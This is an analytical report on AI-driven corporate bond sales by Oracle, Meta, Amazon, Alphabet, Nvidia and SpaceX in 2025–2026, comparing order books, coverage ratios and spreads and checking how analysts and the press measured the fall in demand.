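Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) is the source for Oracle's September peak. That deal shows that a large order book can be a poor predictor of how bonds perform after the sale. The thirty-year bond had a spread of 125 basis points when Oracle sold it and 158 by 30 October, according to PitchBook's *Meta completes $30B bond deal amid AI investment surge*. Even after the rally in February, buyers of the September bonds had more than $1 billion of paper losses.

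Orders for Meta's 2025 bond sale broke a record set in 2018, when the pharmacy chain CVS drew $120 billion of orders for a $40 billion sale, as Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025) reports. Meta's shares fell by as much as 14% on the day of the sale because shareholders disliked its spending plans, so bond and stock investors were already divided before February 2026. According to Treasury & Risk's *Meta Defies AI Spending Gloom with Bond Sale* (2025), bond investors were so keen because they had put money into short- and medium-term investment-grade funds for 25 weeks in a row, and those funds had few additional bonds to buy. Most companies selling bonds in 2025 were only replacing old debt.

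Demand for Amazon's bonds in November was weaker than the sale's 5.3x coverage suggests. The company had been seeking about $12 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*, and the banks cut the forty-year spread from 115 basis points to 85. Investors then withdrew about half of the orders, according to people involved in the sale cited in Hoffman and Laniyan's *US IG Wrap*. Bankers told Hoffman and Laniyan that investors could be choosy because so many bonds were on sale, and that buyers expected Amazon to sell more bonds in 2026.

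Oracle's banks cut the spread by the same 30 basis points in February and lost only a sixth of the orders. This improvement is clearer than any in the peak figures. Price explains part of it, since Oracle's forty-year bond still paid a spread of 195 basis points after the cut, more than twice Amazon's.

### Fears of a wave of AI debt

Investors expected far more borrowing. The five hyperscalers had sold $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, and Tom Curcurro, an analyst at Bank of America, wrote in January that the total for 2026 could exceed $300 billion. A survey by the same bank pointed to about $190 billion. JPMorgan, counting AI and data-centre deals more broadly, projected about $300 billion a year for five years.

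Other Bank of America analysts argued after Oracle's sale that the danger had eased. They said prices already allowed for up to $300 billion of hyperscaler bonds, so only a larger amount would do damage. They cited Meta's bonds, whose spreads narrowed by about three basis points that Monday, but such a small move is weak evidence. Mark Clegg, a trader at Allspring Global Investments, was more enthusiastic. He called the big AI financings the market's "bogeyman" and said it was gone after Oracle's announcement.

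Others doubted that investors had room for so much debt from so few companies. One portfolio manager told IFR that "there is so much Oracle paper around and everyone owns it", and did not expect Oracle's bonds to catch up with those of similar companies. The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026) quotes Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger of Morgan Stanley, who expected a good first reaction but were cautious about the longer term because Oracle's needs over the next three years might test how much the debt markets could absorb. Richard Carter of the wealth manager Quilter Cheviot thought Alphabet's 100-year bond added to the narrative of excessive AI borrowing, but saw "very little sign of any indigestion" in investment-grade bonds.

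Oracle had calmed investors by telling them how much it would borrow and when it would stop. TwentyFour Asset Management warned that hyperscalers that did not provide similar information might have to pay higher spreads. A few days later, on Friday 6 February, Amazon filed the paperwork for another bond sale.

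## How did demand change between March and June?

Amazon came to market on 10 March, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, and sold more bonds than any company had ever sold at once.

### Amazon's wartime sale

On Monday 9 March, oil prices jumped by 30% and no company could sell new bonds in the US, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Markets steadied overnight. At about 7:30 on Tuesday morning, New York time, Amazon announced a dollar sale and a euro sale together, too late to price the euro bonds that day. One of Amazon's bankers told IFR that the banks accepted the extra day because they wanted the dollar sale to set the tone.

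Amazon raised $37 billion in 11 tranches, with maturities from two to 50 years, and €14.5 billion in another eight. The two sales totalled $53.8 billion, beating the $49 billion record the phone company Verizon had held since 2013. Amazon needed the money for data centres and for an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The sales took its debt to $122 billion, from $58 billion at the end of October.

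Investors ordered about $126 billion of the dollar bonds, and $119 billion of those orders remained at the end. MUFG (2026), a Japanese bank, ranks the $119 billion as the largest final order book ever for a US investment-grade bond, ahead of $116 billion for Meta in October 2025 and $109 billion for Oracle in February.

Amazon's coverage was still well below Oracle's, at 3.4x on the higher count and 3.2x on the final book, compared with 5.2x and 4.4x for Oracle. The difference is due to the size of the sale. Amazon sold $12 billion more in bonds than Oracle had, and its final book would have covered a sale of Oracle's size 4.8 times.

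Few investors withdrew when the banks cut the spread, either. The fifty-year bond opened at 155 basis points over Treasuries and ended at 130. At the withdrawal rate Hotchkiss and colleagues measured, a cut of 25 basis points would drive away about a fifth of the orders, but Amazon lost only about 6%. (The $126 billion peak comes from a story published around the time of the sale, so the true peak may have been higher and the loss larger.) Investors also had many other bonds to choose from. Honeywell sold $16 billion on the same day, and MUFG counts $66 billion of US corporate bonds sold that day in total, compared with the previous one-day record of $52 billion.

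The March sale gives no sign that investors wanted less of Amazon's debt. It is weaker evidence of demand for AI debt in general, because some buyers seem to have wanted a safe investment. Slawomir Soroczynski of Crown Agents Investment Management told Treasury & Risk that Amazon was too strong a borrower to represent the wider credit market, and that its bonds offered an alternative to Treasuries, which were exposed to inflation and the US deficit. Robert Tipp of PGIM Fixed Income thought companies cared more about their credit quality than governments did. Investors who bought Amazon's bonds for these reasons may not have particularly wanted to finance data centres.

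Amazon did pay a higher spread than in November, when its forty-year bond ended at 85 basis points. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) files to sell corporate debt* gives an opening spread of 145 basis points for the new forty-year bond. If the banks cut that by 25 basis points, as they did for the fifty-year bond, the final spread was about 120. The war and the much larger size of the deal probably each explain some of the increase.

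The euro bonds attracted far fewer orders relative to their size. IFR puts total orders for the dollar and euro sales at $158 billion. Subtracting the final dollar book leaves about $39 billion of orders for $16.8 billion of euro bonds, or 2.3x. That was still enough for the largest corporate bond sale in euros. GlobalCapital's *Amazon delivers record breaking euro bond debut* (2026) describes strong demand for all eight tranches, though Amazon paid somewhat more than Alphabet.

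### Meta gets fewer orders at a higher price

Meta's sale on 30 April is the first that seems to show a real loss of demand. The company had just raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, and its shares were having their worst day in six months. Meta sought $20 billion to $25 billion, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Commences Six-Part High-Grade US Debt Sale* (2026), and sold $25 billion in six tranches.

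Bloomberg's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reports that orders for Meta's bonds peaked at $96 billion, or 3.8 times the amount on sale, compared with $125 billion, or 4.2 times, in October 2025.

Meta's coverage fell from 4.2x in October to 3.8x, which was still above Amazon's ratio in March. The fall is larger than it looks because Meta was selling one-sixth fewer bonds than in October, which should have raised the ratio. Hotchkiss and colleagues' estimate of the effect of deal size implies roughly half a point more coverage for the smaller sale, or about 4.7x. Meta fell almost a full point short of that, though the estimate is a rough guide at best for deals this big.

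Meta also paid more to borrow. The spread on its forty-year bond opened as high as 180 basis points and ended at 147, compared with 110 in October, according to The Technology Express' *Meta Raises $25B Bonds as AI Debt Demand Weakens*. Spreads on nearly all the other tranches were higher than in October. Less padding of orders alone would not have forced Meta to pay more. The same company offered higher spreads on less debt, and orders fell by 23%.

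Demand may have weakened because investors already owned a lot of Meta's debt, which The Technology Express puts at nearly $87 billion, up from $27 billion in 2022. This is more plausible than the drop in Meta's shares, since a bigger drop in October did not put bond investors off. The wider market doesn't explain much either, as the average spread on BBB-rated bonds was about 95 basis points in early February and about 100 in late June.

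### Borrowing in other currencies

Alphabet next sold bonds on 5 May, in euros and Canadian dollars. "The dollar market is becoming crowded," Karl Schamotta, chief market strategist at the payments company Corpay, said in Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026).

Selling in other currencies helps because many bond funds limit how much they hold of any one company, or measure themselves against an index in which each company has a fixed weight. A dollar fund that already holds as much Alphabet debt as it can may have to refuse more at any ordinary price, while a Canadian fund with its own index may own none. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026) largely attributes hyperscalers' sales of very long bonds, even in euros and Swiss francs, to these constraints. Companies rarely borrow for 25 years or more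 in those two currencies.

| Sale | Amount sold | Orders | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, sterling, February | £5.5 billion | £30 billion | 5.5x |
| Amazon, euros, March | €14.5 billion | about €34 billion (by subtraction) | 2.3x |
| Alphabet, euros, May | €9 billion | €25.2 billion, later €18.3 billion | 2.8x, later 2.0x |
| Alphabet, Canadian dollars, May | C$8.5 billion | over C$20 billion | 2.4x |
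| Amazon, Canadian dollars, June | C$14 billion | C$28 billion | 2.0x |

The two figures for Alphabet's euro sale come from successive versions of one Bloomberg story. The earlier version, carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026), reported more than €25.2 billion of bids during the sale. After pricing, the total was just over €18.3 billion, so investors had withdrawn more than a quarter of their orders.

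Demand for the euro bonds may have weakened slightly. Alphabet sold much less than Amazon had in March but had lower coverage, although the figure for Amazon is only an estimate. Alphabet's average new-issue concession was 8.8 basis points, compared with 7.8 on its previous deal. That increase is too small to show much about demand, especially as the new sale was Alphabet's largest ever in euros. Ian Horn, a portfolio manager at Muzinich, thought the price compensated investors for the difficulty of absorbing so many bonds and did not necessarily reflect Alphabet's finances. He saw a chance to earn more without buying bonds from riskier companies.

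The following Monday, Alphabet was offering bonds in yen. Its executives had stayed up all night to pitch them to investors in Tokyo, according to Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026). It sold ¥576.5 billion ($3.6 billion), beating Berkshire Hathaway's ¥430 billion record for a foreign company. Mizuho Securities called demand strong in Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion*, but it was one of the banks selling the bonds. By May, roughly half of the $86 billion Alphabet had borrowed since the start of 2025 was in currencies other than the dollar, according to The Star's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for AI deal* (2026).

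Amazon sold its first Swiss franc bonds on 12 May, raising CHF 2.82 billion in six tranches of up to 25 years. The banks enlarged the deal several times as orders came in, but every spread ended near the middle of its initial range, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sells Swiss Franc Bond Offering in Record Six Parts* (2026). Amazon seems to have used the demand to borrow more instead of pushing for the lowest spread.

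In June Amazon raised C$14 billion in Canada, breaking the record Alphabet had set a month earlier. Amazon attracted about C$8 billion more in orders than Alphabet, but its coverage was lower, at 2.0x against 2.4x, because the sale size rose more than orders in percentage terms.

Amazon's Canadian bond sale strained the market. Wealth Professional's *Tech giant raises $14 billion in Canada's largest corporate bond sale* reports that fund managers paid for Amazon's bonds by selling other high-quality bonds, including long-dated utility bonds and the notes they had just bought from Alphabet. The thirty-year tranche alone was C$4.75 billion, while the Canadian government usually auctions its own thirty-year bonds C$3 billion at a time. Chris Whelan of TD Securities expected that "each deal will feel a bit heavier for the next month".

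Even so, spreads on Canadian investment-grade corporate bonds rose by only about two basis points, to 84.5, still more than 30% below their five-year average. Since early 2025, Canada's main bond index has included new "maple" bonds, which are Canadian-dollar bonds from foreign borrowers, so funds that track the index have to buy some.

Coverage in euros and Canadian dollars stayed between two and three times throughout, even though the companies kept setting size records. The drop from 5.5x to 2.0x in the table was not a steady decline, because Alphabet's sterling sale included the 100-year bond, which British pension funds and insurers were unusually keen to own, and all the later sales were in different markets.

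### Nvidia and the meaning of "hyperscaler"

The next two big dollar bond sales came from Nvidia and SpaceX, which are not strictly hyperscalers. Hyperscalers use their data centres to run their own online services and to rent out computing capacity (Gerut, 2026, *Amazon's $25 billion 'surprise' bond sale dangled extra yield*). Nvidia designs the chips used in those data centres, so much of the hyperscalers' spending is Nvidia's income. SpaceX is closer to a hyperscaler because it has bought the AI developer xAI and is building data centres, but it also launches rockets and runs the satellite internet service Starlink, its only profitable division.

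Investors had practical reasons to treat these companies as one group. If AI earns less than expected, Nvidia's sales and the hyperscalers' cloud income could fall together, so a fund manager who wants to limit that risk has to count Nvidia's bonds alongside Amazon's. The companies also compete for the same money. John Lloyd of Janus Henderson said in *测试市场极限* (后, 2026) that many investors already held so much AI-related debt that they had to sell some hyperscaler bonds before buying new ones. The data firm Dealogic counts six companies as AI borrowers, including Nvidia and SpaceX but not Microsoft.

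Nvidia sold $25 billion of bonds in seven tranches on 15 June, its first sale since 2021, when it raised $5 billion. It hardly needed the cash. Its operations had generated $49 billion after capital spending in the latest quarter, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars*.

Nvidia's $25 billion sale drew $85 billion in orders, or 3.4x coverage. Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala report in *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* that the company had first sought $20 billion, which the same orders would have covered about 4.3x. Meta had drawn $11 billion more in orders for a sale of the same size six weeks earlier, even though Nvidia was rich and investors held few of its bonds. Nvidia's smaller book doesn't prove that demand had fallen since April, because a safer borrower pays a lower spread, which puts off investors who want yield.

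The bonds' early trading was more worrying. By 26 June, the spread on Nvidia's twenty-year bond had widened by 8 basis points and the spread on its thirty-year bond by a similar amount, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). A widening of that size lowers the price of a twenty-year bond by about 1%. The loss isn't severe, but banks aim for a small gain in early trading.

### SpaceX's order book

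SpaceX priced its first bonds on 23 June, less than two weeks after raising $86 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. Its market value had just fallen by more than $600 billion in three days. The company planned to use the money from the bonds mainly to repay a bridge loan, which is a short-term loan that funds a company until it arranges longer-term borrowing (SpaceX, 2026).

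SpaceX sold $25 billion of bonds, after first seeking $20 billion. Orders peaked at almost $90 billion and fell to $73 billion, according to people familiar with the sale cited in Treasury & Risk's *SpaceX's $25 billion bond sale meets skepticism from debt investors* (2026). Coverage therefore fell from about 3.6x to 2.9x. JRJ's *AI融资狂潮降温* (2026), a Chinese report, also gives $73 billion as the final figure. The drop in orders, about 19%, was almost exactly the norm in Hotchkiss and colleagues' sample.

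Four of the dollar sales between February and June were for about $25 billion each, so differences in deal size matter little when comparing them.

| Dollar bond sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Peak coverage | Final book | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, 2 February | $25 billion | $129 billion | 5.2x | $109 billion | 4.4x |
| Alphabet, 9 February | $20 billion | $103 billion | 5.2x | – | – |
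| Amazon, 10 March | $37 billion | $126 billion | 3.4x | $119 billion | 3.2x |
| Meta, 30 April | $25 billion | $96 billion | 3.8x | – | – |
| Nvidia, 15 June | $25 billion | $85 billion | 3.4x | – | – |
| SpaceX, 23 June | $25 billion | $90 billion | 3.6x | $73 billion | 2.9x |

Oracle and SpaceX are the most useful pair to compare. Both are rated in the BBB tier, both were burning cash to build data centres, and their bonds offered nearly the same spreads. Oracle's ten-year and thirty-year bonds had final spreads of 145 and 180 basis points, and SpaceX's had 140 and 175. Yet SpaceX's final order book was a third smaller than Oracle's.

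Some of that difference was specific to SpaceX. It had never sold bonds before, and the rating agency Fitch called its dependence on its founder, Elon Musk, a "key rating constraint". Oracle had promised to sell no more bonds in 2026, while investors expected SpaceX to borrow billions more in the coming years, so they had less reason to hurry. On the other hand, SpaceX had about $100 billion of cash. I think a weaker market probably explains some of the gap, but not all of it.

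Investors had also become less willing to lend for long periods. In February, the twenty- to forty-year tranches of Oracle's sale made up 40% of the deal and had peak coverage of 5.7x, higher than that of its shorter bonds. SpaceX's twenty- and thirty-year bonds made up only 24% of its sale, and they lost the most orders as the banks cut the spread. Demand was strongest for the five-year notes. Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management gave a reason for caution about SpaceX in particular: "The equity market owns the upside, bondholders don't." If SpaceX's data centres in space succeed, its bondholders still get only their interest and money back.

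### SpaceX's bonds fall

SpaceX's bonds lost value as soon as they began trading. Within three days, one large dealer was quoting the thirty-year bond at a spread as much as 28 basis points wider than at issue, which erased all of the banks' cut. Investors had paper losses of about $305 million on the deal, measured against Treasuries. Traders told Advisor Perspectives that they couldn't recall another recent deal whose spread widened so sharply. Oracle's longest bonds had also weakened in their first week, but by 15 to 20 basis points.

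The traders blamed "fast money", meaning hedge funds and others who had bought the bonds to resell them quickly. JRJ describes the selling as profit-taking, but the bonds fell from the start, so these buyers more likely sold to limit their losses. The $5 billion SpaceX added to the deal would have made the drop worse, because it filled the orders of investors who might otherwise have bought afterwards. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, named the larger size as one cause, along with the fall in SpaceX's shares and uncertainty about how to price its risks.

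Kondelidou of the fund manager Liontrust argues in *SpaceX from a bond investor's perspective* that much of the widening came from who happened to own the bonds, not from any change in SpaceX's ability to repay. That is a reasonable account of the first few days, but a wave of flipping should pass quickly, and these bonds kept falling. By 13 July the yield on the thirty-year bond had climbed from about 6.7% at issue to 7.3%, according to 后, which implies a price of about 92 cents per dollar of face value. Some of the rise may have come from Treasury yields, which affect every dollar bond. But Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*, reports that by 17 July SpaceX's debt was trading at levels comparable to junk bonds, despite its investment-grade ratings.

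Investors had not turned against every AI borrower by the end of June. Spreads on the longer dollar bonds that Alphabet sold in February had narrowed since the sale, while US companies were selling a record amount of investment-grade debt for the month. Alphabet has a much higher credit rating than SpaceX and had borrowed in other currencies in the spring. It also announced in June that it would sell more than $80 billion of shares in 2026. That should help its bondholders, although the benefit was reportedly limited because investors took the plan as a sign that Alphabet would spend and borrow even more.

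## What happened in Amazon's July sale?

On Tuesday 7 July, two weeks after SpaceX's sale, Amazon offered another $25 billion of dollar bonds. Bank of America called the deal a "surprise". Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX together sold $75 billion of bonds in just over three weeks. With Amazon's sale, JRJ counts seven technology bond sales of at least $25 billion in 2026, more than in the previous six years combined.

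Conditions were worse than in the winter. Technology shares had recently fallen, and Campe Goodman, a portfolio manager at Wellington Management, told 后 that credit markets had faced two large shocks in 2026, the conflict in the Middle East and the AI boom. Inflation was above target, and the new Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh, had hinted in June that interest rates would stay high. Investors could so earn a decent yield on short-term Treasuries without taking any company's risk. Goldman Sachs, one of the four banks that led Amazon's sale, had advised clients the weekend before to hedge against a bubble in hyperscaler debt, 董 reports in *AI“无底洞”！亚马逊再发债250亿美元，AI概念债券遭全线抛售*.

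Amazon had little spare cash. Its operations generated $148.5 billion in the year to March, 30% more than a year earlier, but it spent nearly all of that on property and equipment. That left free cash flow of $1.2 billion, down from $25.9 billion. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, had told analysts in April that the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, must pay for land, power, buildings and chips six months to two years before it profits from them. On those figures, Amazon could just about pay for its data centres itself, but had almost nothing left for its planned investment in OpenAI or for repaying old debt.

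### The eight tranches

Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Amazon, lists the size and interest rate of each tranche. The spreads come from *Amazon secures $25 billion for AI buildout as bond demand cools* (2026).

| Maturity | Amount sold | Interest rate | Final spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (floating) | $0.75 billion | SOFR + 0.58% | 58 bp over SOFR |
| 3 years | $3.5 billion | 4.600% | 40 bp |
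| 5 years | $4.25 billion | 4.800% | 55 bp |
| 7 years | $3.0 billion | 5.100% | 70 bp |
| 10 years | $4.5 billion | 5.300% | 80 bp |
| 20 years | $2.75 billion | 6.000% | 100 bp |
| 30 years | $4.0 billion | 6.100% | 110 bp |
| 40 years | $2.25 billion | 6.250% | 125 bp |

SOFR is a benchmark rate for overnight loans in the US, so the interest on the first tranche moves with short-term rates. The other seven pay fixed rates. The ten-year bond's 5.3%, for example, is a Treasury yield of about 4.5% plus the spread.

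The fixed-rate bonds will cost Amazon about $1.3 billion a year in interest, less than 1% of its operating cash flow. Moody's rates the company A1, S&P AA and Fitch AA-. According to The DESK's *Amazon issues bumper debt offering*, Amazon's operating income for the second quarter was $27.5 billion, up 43% from a year earlier. Fear of default therefore can't explain much of what happened to the order book.

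### How the sale lost $21 billion of orders

The banks first offered the forty-year tranche at about 145 basis points over Treasuries, and orders for the whole deal peaked at $62 billion, or 2.5 times the amount sold. The banks then cut the spread on that tranche to 125 basis points and cut the spreads on all the other tranches too. Investors withdrew about a third of their orders. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* puts the final book at almost $41 billion, or 1.6 times the amount sold.

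A loss of a third is large for a cut of 20 basis points. At the average rate Hotchkiss and colleagues measured, Amazon would have lost about 16% of its orders and finished with around $52 billion. Dividing the orders lost by the cut in spread allows a rough comparison with earlier sales:

| Dollar bond sale | Cut in spread on the longest bond | Orders lost | Loss per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
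| Amazon, November 2025 | 30 bp | about 50% | 1.7% |
| Oracle, February 2026 | 30 bp | 16% | 0.5% |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 25 bp | 6% | 0.2% |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 20 bp | 34% | 1.7% |

The table uses the cut on one tranche to represent the whole deal, so small differences between deals mean little. The gap between March and July is far too big to be a result of that approximation. In March investors kept their orders almost regardless of the spread, while in July many of them wanted Amazon's bonds at a spread of 145 basis points but not at 125.

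Investors had been just as sensitive to price in November, and not only with Amazon. 9fin reported that a euro bond from Magnum Ice Cream, a company Unilever was spinning off, lost a similar share of its orders around that time. So July was partly a return to how investors had behaved before the enthusiasm of early 2026. But Amazon started with orders for only 2.5 times the bonds on sale in July, compared with 5.3 times in November, when it could comfortably lose half its orders.

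Padding may account for some of the withdrawals. In March Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds against a final book of $119 billion, so the average investor received about 31% of its order. A fund that wanted $100 million in July and expected to receive the same share would have ordered about $320 million. But the banks had enough bonds to fill 61% of the final book, which would have given that fund nearly $200 million. Once it realised how small the book was, it would have had good reason to cut its order, even if it still wanted $100 million. Outsiders can't tell how much of the $21 billion investors withdrew for this reason and how much they withdrew because the yield was too low.

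Amazon may have been right to accept the loss of orders. If the banks cut every spread by the same 20 basis points, Amazon saves about $50 million in interest in the first year. It also still had $16 billion more in orders than it needed. But it had less room to bargain than in November. Orders fell by roughly $1 billion for each basis point, and at that rate another cut of about 16 basis points would have left just enough to cover the sale, with no margin for inflated orders.

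SiliconANGLE's *Amazon launches $25B bond sale to fund AI infrastructure* (2026) said demand "ran hot", while GlobalCapital thought the same order book would be a triumph for most borrowers but looked underwhelming for Amazon. GlobalCapital's reading is better, since Amazon had finished with nearly three times as many orders four months earlier.

### Fewer orders for the thirty-year bond

Demand was weaker for the longer bonds. Bankers and investors told the Financial Times that the five-year tranche drew about 20% more orders than the thirty-year one, according to the Chinese report *硅谷疯狂举债，市场凶猛抛售* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

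The five-year tranche was also slightly larger, at $4.25 billion compared with $4 billion, so its coverage was only about 13% higher. The gap was in the opposite direction in Oracle's February sale, where peak orders were 4.8 times the amount sold for the thirty-year bond and 4.5 times for the five-year bond.

Amazon nonetheless sold a lot of long-term debt. The twenty-, thirty- and forty-year tranches made up 36% of the sale, compared with 24% of SpaceX's two weeks earlier. Amazon could have sold more five-year bonds to get better coverage, but it would then have had to refinance them in 2031 at whatever rate investors demanded. It seems to have accepted lower coverage to avoid that risk.

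### The price Amazon paid

Andrzej Skiba, who heads US fixed income at RBC's BlueBay, expected a new-issue concession of 10 to 15 basis points. Bank of America put it at 18 to 21 on the longest bonds, and JRJ gives a range of 12 to 22. All three estimates are far above the 2026 average for investment-grade sales, which JRJ puts at about 4 basis points.

The higher estimates of the concession are probably fair. The sale was a surprise, so investors had little chance to sell Amazon's older bonds beforehand, and much of the selling came on the day itself. Earlier selling would have made the concession look smaller.

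金融界's *AI融资“轰炸”债市！亚马逊(AMZN.US)250亿美元发债引发科技债抛售* (2026) reports, using data from the US system that records bond trades, that the spread on an older Amazon bond, a 5.65% bond due in 2046, widened that day by about 21 basis points, to 97. That implies a spread of about 76 beforehand. Amazon's new bond due in the same year paid a spread of 100.

An investor who owned the old bond could sell it and buy the new one, which carried the same risk and paid 24 basis points more. As investors did this, the old bond's price fell and its spread rose, until the gap between the two bonds was only 3 basis points. The concession Amazon paid on its new twenty-year debt was therefore 24 basis points measured against the old bond's earlier spread, but only 3 measured against its spread after the selling.

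The first measurement is the better guide to what the sale cost Amazon, because it shows how much more the company had to pay than the market rate before the announcement. The second is closer to the discount buyers received, which was tiny. The sale had in effect repriced Amazon's long-dated debt by about 20 basis points. Sage Advisory, an investment manager cited by Murugaboopathy (2026), saw a move of the same size in a thirty-year bond that Amazon had issued earlier in the year.

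A rise of 21 basis points lowers the price of a twenty-year bond by about 2.4%. Investors who had bought Amazon's earlier bonds and kept them therefore lost money on paper, which may make them more careful about buying bonds from a company that might soon sell more.

### Other companies' bonds fall too

Investors also sold other technology companies' bonds. Bank of America found that spreads on hyperscalers' bonds widened by 6 to 15 basis points that day, and 金融界 lists technology among the weakest sectors in the market for existing investment-grade bonds. Bonds that Amazon and Alphabet had sold in Canadian dollars also weakened.

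The spread on Alphabet's 5.75% bond due in 2066 widened by about 12 basis points, to 98. This is probably the forty-year bond that Alphabet sold in February at a spread of 95. If so, Amazon's borrowing reversed all of the narrowing since February in a single day.

John Lloyd of Janus Henderson compared investors who sold old hyperscaler bonds to pay for Amazon's new ones to people who sell one house to buy another, but he added that this market already had plenty of similar bonds for sale. He did not think the companies' finances had got worse. His account fits the trading better than a sudden loss of faith in AI, because 7 July brought a large supply of new bonds and no comparable news about the companies' profits.

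Bank of America also thought the sale helped push the ten-year Treasury yield up by 8 basis points. That is harder to establish because inflation, the war and the Federal Reserve also move Treasury yields. Whatever the cause, if Treasury yields rise before pricing, a company borrowing at a fixed rate pays as much extra as it would if its spread rose by the same amount.

Amazon's new bonds also lost value after the sale. According to 李's *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮* (2026), the spread on the ten-year bond widened by as much as 7 basis points in the following days, which lowers its price by about half a percent. The drop was much smaller than SpaceX's, but Amazon had already paid a large concession. Investors probably wanted fewer of its bonds at the old price. If they had only stopped padding their orders, Amazon should have paid its usual spread and the bonds should have traded normally.

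### Bank of America's verdict

Bank of America told clients that "investors are pushing back" and that the sale should add to uncertainty about how much more the AI companies would borrow. Gerut reports that the bank judged Amazon's overall new-issue performance the weakest of any hyperscaler since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025.

That comparison can't rest on the value of orders, because Meta's sale had drawn a record $125 billion. It makes more sense if it also takes into account the concession and how the bonds traded. It also leaves out SpaceX, which is not strictly a hyperscaler and whose bonds had fallen much further in June. Bank of America was not among the four lead banks, so it had less reason than they did to make the deal look good.

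The bank did not think the pushback was serious yet. Investors mostly expected the heavy spending, it wrote, and demand was still robust. This fit its analysts' view in February that bond prices already allowed for up to $300 billion of hyperscaler borrowing in 2026. By the bank's count, the hyperscalers had sold $194 billion by 7 July.

But there was less room left than those figures suggest. If the hyperscalers had kept borrowing at the same pace, they would have passed $300 billion in October. Amazon had sold $92 billion of the $194 billion, so its plans for the rest of the year mattered more than any other company's.

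### "No more dollars this year"

Amazon tried to reassure investors on this point. People familiar with the sale told Bloomberg that it covered the rest of the company's dollar funding needs for 2026 and that any further dollar bonds would be "opportunistic", according to Transport Topics. Some reports were broader. Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, wrote that Amazon had told the banks it did not plan to issue any more debt at all that year, and SiliconANGLE reported much the same.

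Euronext reports that Amazon sold its first sterling bonds in September, which fits the narrower version. An investor who had relied on the broader version would have been surprised a second time, although the sale would have mattered less to a fund that buys only dollar bonds.

The message resembled Oracle's promise in February to hold only one bond sale in 2026, but it was weaker. Unlike Oracle's published plan, Amazon's assurance reached the press through unnamed people during the sale, came with no new equity, and left the company free to sell more dollar bonds if conditions suited it. The assurance gave investors who believed it a reason to buy in July, since they might not get another chance that year. Even so, investors withdrew a third of the orders when the banks cut the spread.

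## Does the fall from 5x to under 2x hold when like is compared with like?

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, claimed that coverage fell from nearly 5x to below 2x in a short note published on 15 July, eight days after Amazon's sale. The published totals for individual deals support a fall of roughly that size, but no single way of counting gives both numbers. Between Oracle's sale in February and Amazon's in July, peak orders fell from 5.2 to 2.5 times the amount sold, and final orders fell from 4.4 to 1.6 times. The ratio dropped by about 2.7 on either measure, but it ended below 2x only on final orders.

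### What Apollo counted

Slok used Bloomberg data and divided the "reported investor orders" for each tranche by the amount issued. In Apollo's note, he did not name the deals, say whether he used peak or final orders, or explain how he averaged the tranches.

How the ratios are averaged probably matters little. A simple average of the peak ratios on Oracle's eight tranches is 5.3x, compared with 5.2x for the whole deal. Including other currencies would change the ratios for some months more. IFR's total for Amazon's dollar and euro sales in March gives a ratio of 2.9x, compared with 3.2x for the dollar bonds alone.

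The choice between peak and final orders affects the comparison most. Oracle's and Alphabet's peak books in February together came to 5.1 times the bonds they sold. If Alphabet then lost the average share of its orders, a little under a fifth, the two final books together came to about $190 billion, or 4.2x. Slok's "nearly 5x" is between these ratios, somewhat closer to the peak. His July figure of under 2x must be close to Amazon's final ratio, because Amazon's peak was well above 2x.

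He may therefore have compared peak orders in February with final orders in July, perhaps unknowingly, since the press reports whichever total its sources provide. That would exaggerate the fall. Coverage drops 68% on that comparison, from 5.1x to 1.6x, but 51% if both figures use peak orders and about 61% if both use final orders.

Apollo also has an interest in the subject because it finances AI projects and describes itself as a "key financing partner" for innovative industries. Slok concluded that investors may need wider spreads to absorb more hyperscaler bonds, and wider spreads would benefit a firm that lends to the same industry. This is a reason to check his figures against other sources, though the deal totals show that coverage did fall.

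### How Fortune and UBS mixed the measures

Press reports on Amazon's two sales gave four different ratios of orders to bonds on offer. Gerut, writing in Fortune the day after the July sale, reported that the ratio had fallen from 3.2 in March to 2.5. Ma repeated the comparison nine days later in an article about Slok's note. Both articles compared July's peak figure with March's final one.

The Swiss bank UBS made the opposite mistake in a report of 27 July, which 华尔街见闻 summarised. It compared the final July figure of 1.6x with a March figure of 3.4x that comes from the higher count of $126 billion.

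| March | July | Fall in coverage | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final, 3.2x | Peak, 2.5x | 23% | Fortune |
| Peak, 3.4x | Peak, 2.5x | 27% | – |
| Final, 3.2x | Final, 1.6x | 49% | GlobalCapital |
| Peak, 3.4x | Final, 1.6x | 52% | UBS |

Fortune's comparison shows coverage falling by less than a quarter, while UBS's shows it falling by more than half. UBS's result is still close to the correct figure for final orders, because investors withdrew so few orders in March that withdrawals barely changed that month's coverage. Fortune's comparison is more misleading because it leaves out the withdrawal of a third of July's orders when the banks cut the spread.

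GlobalCapital compared final with final, which is the better choice for judging what investors would buy at the price Amazon got.

### Peak and final ratios for each sale

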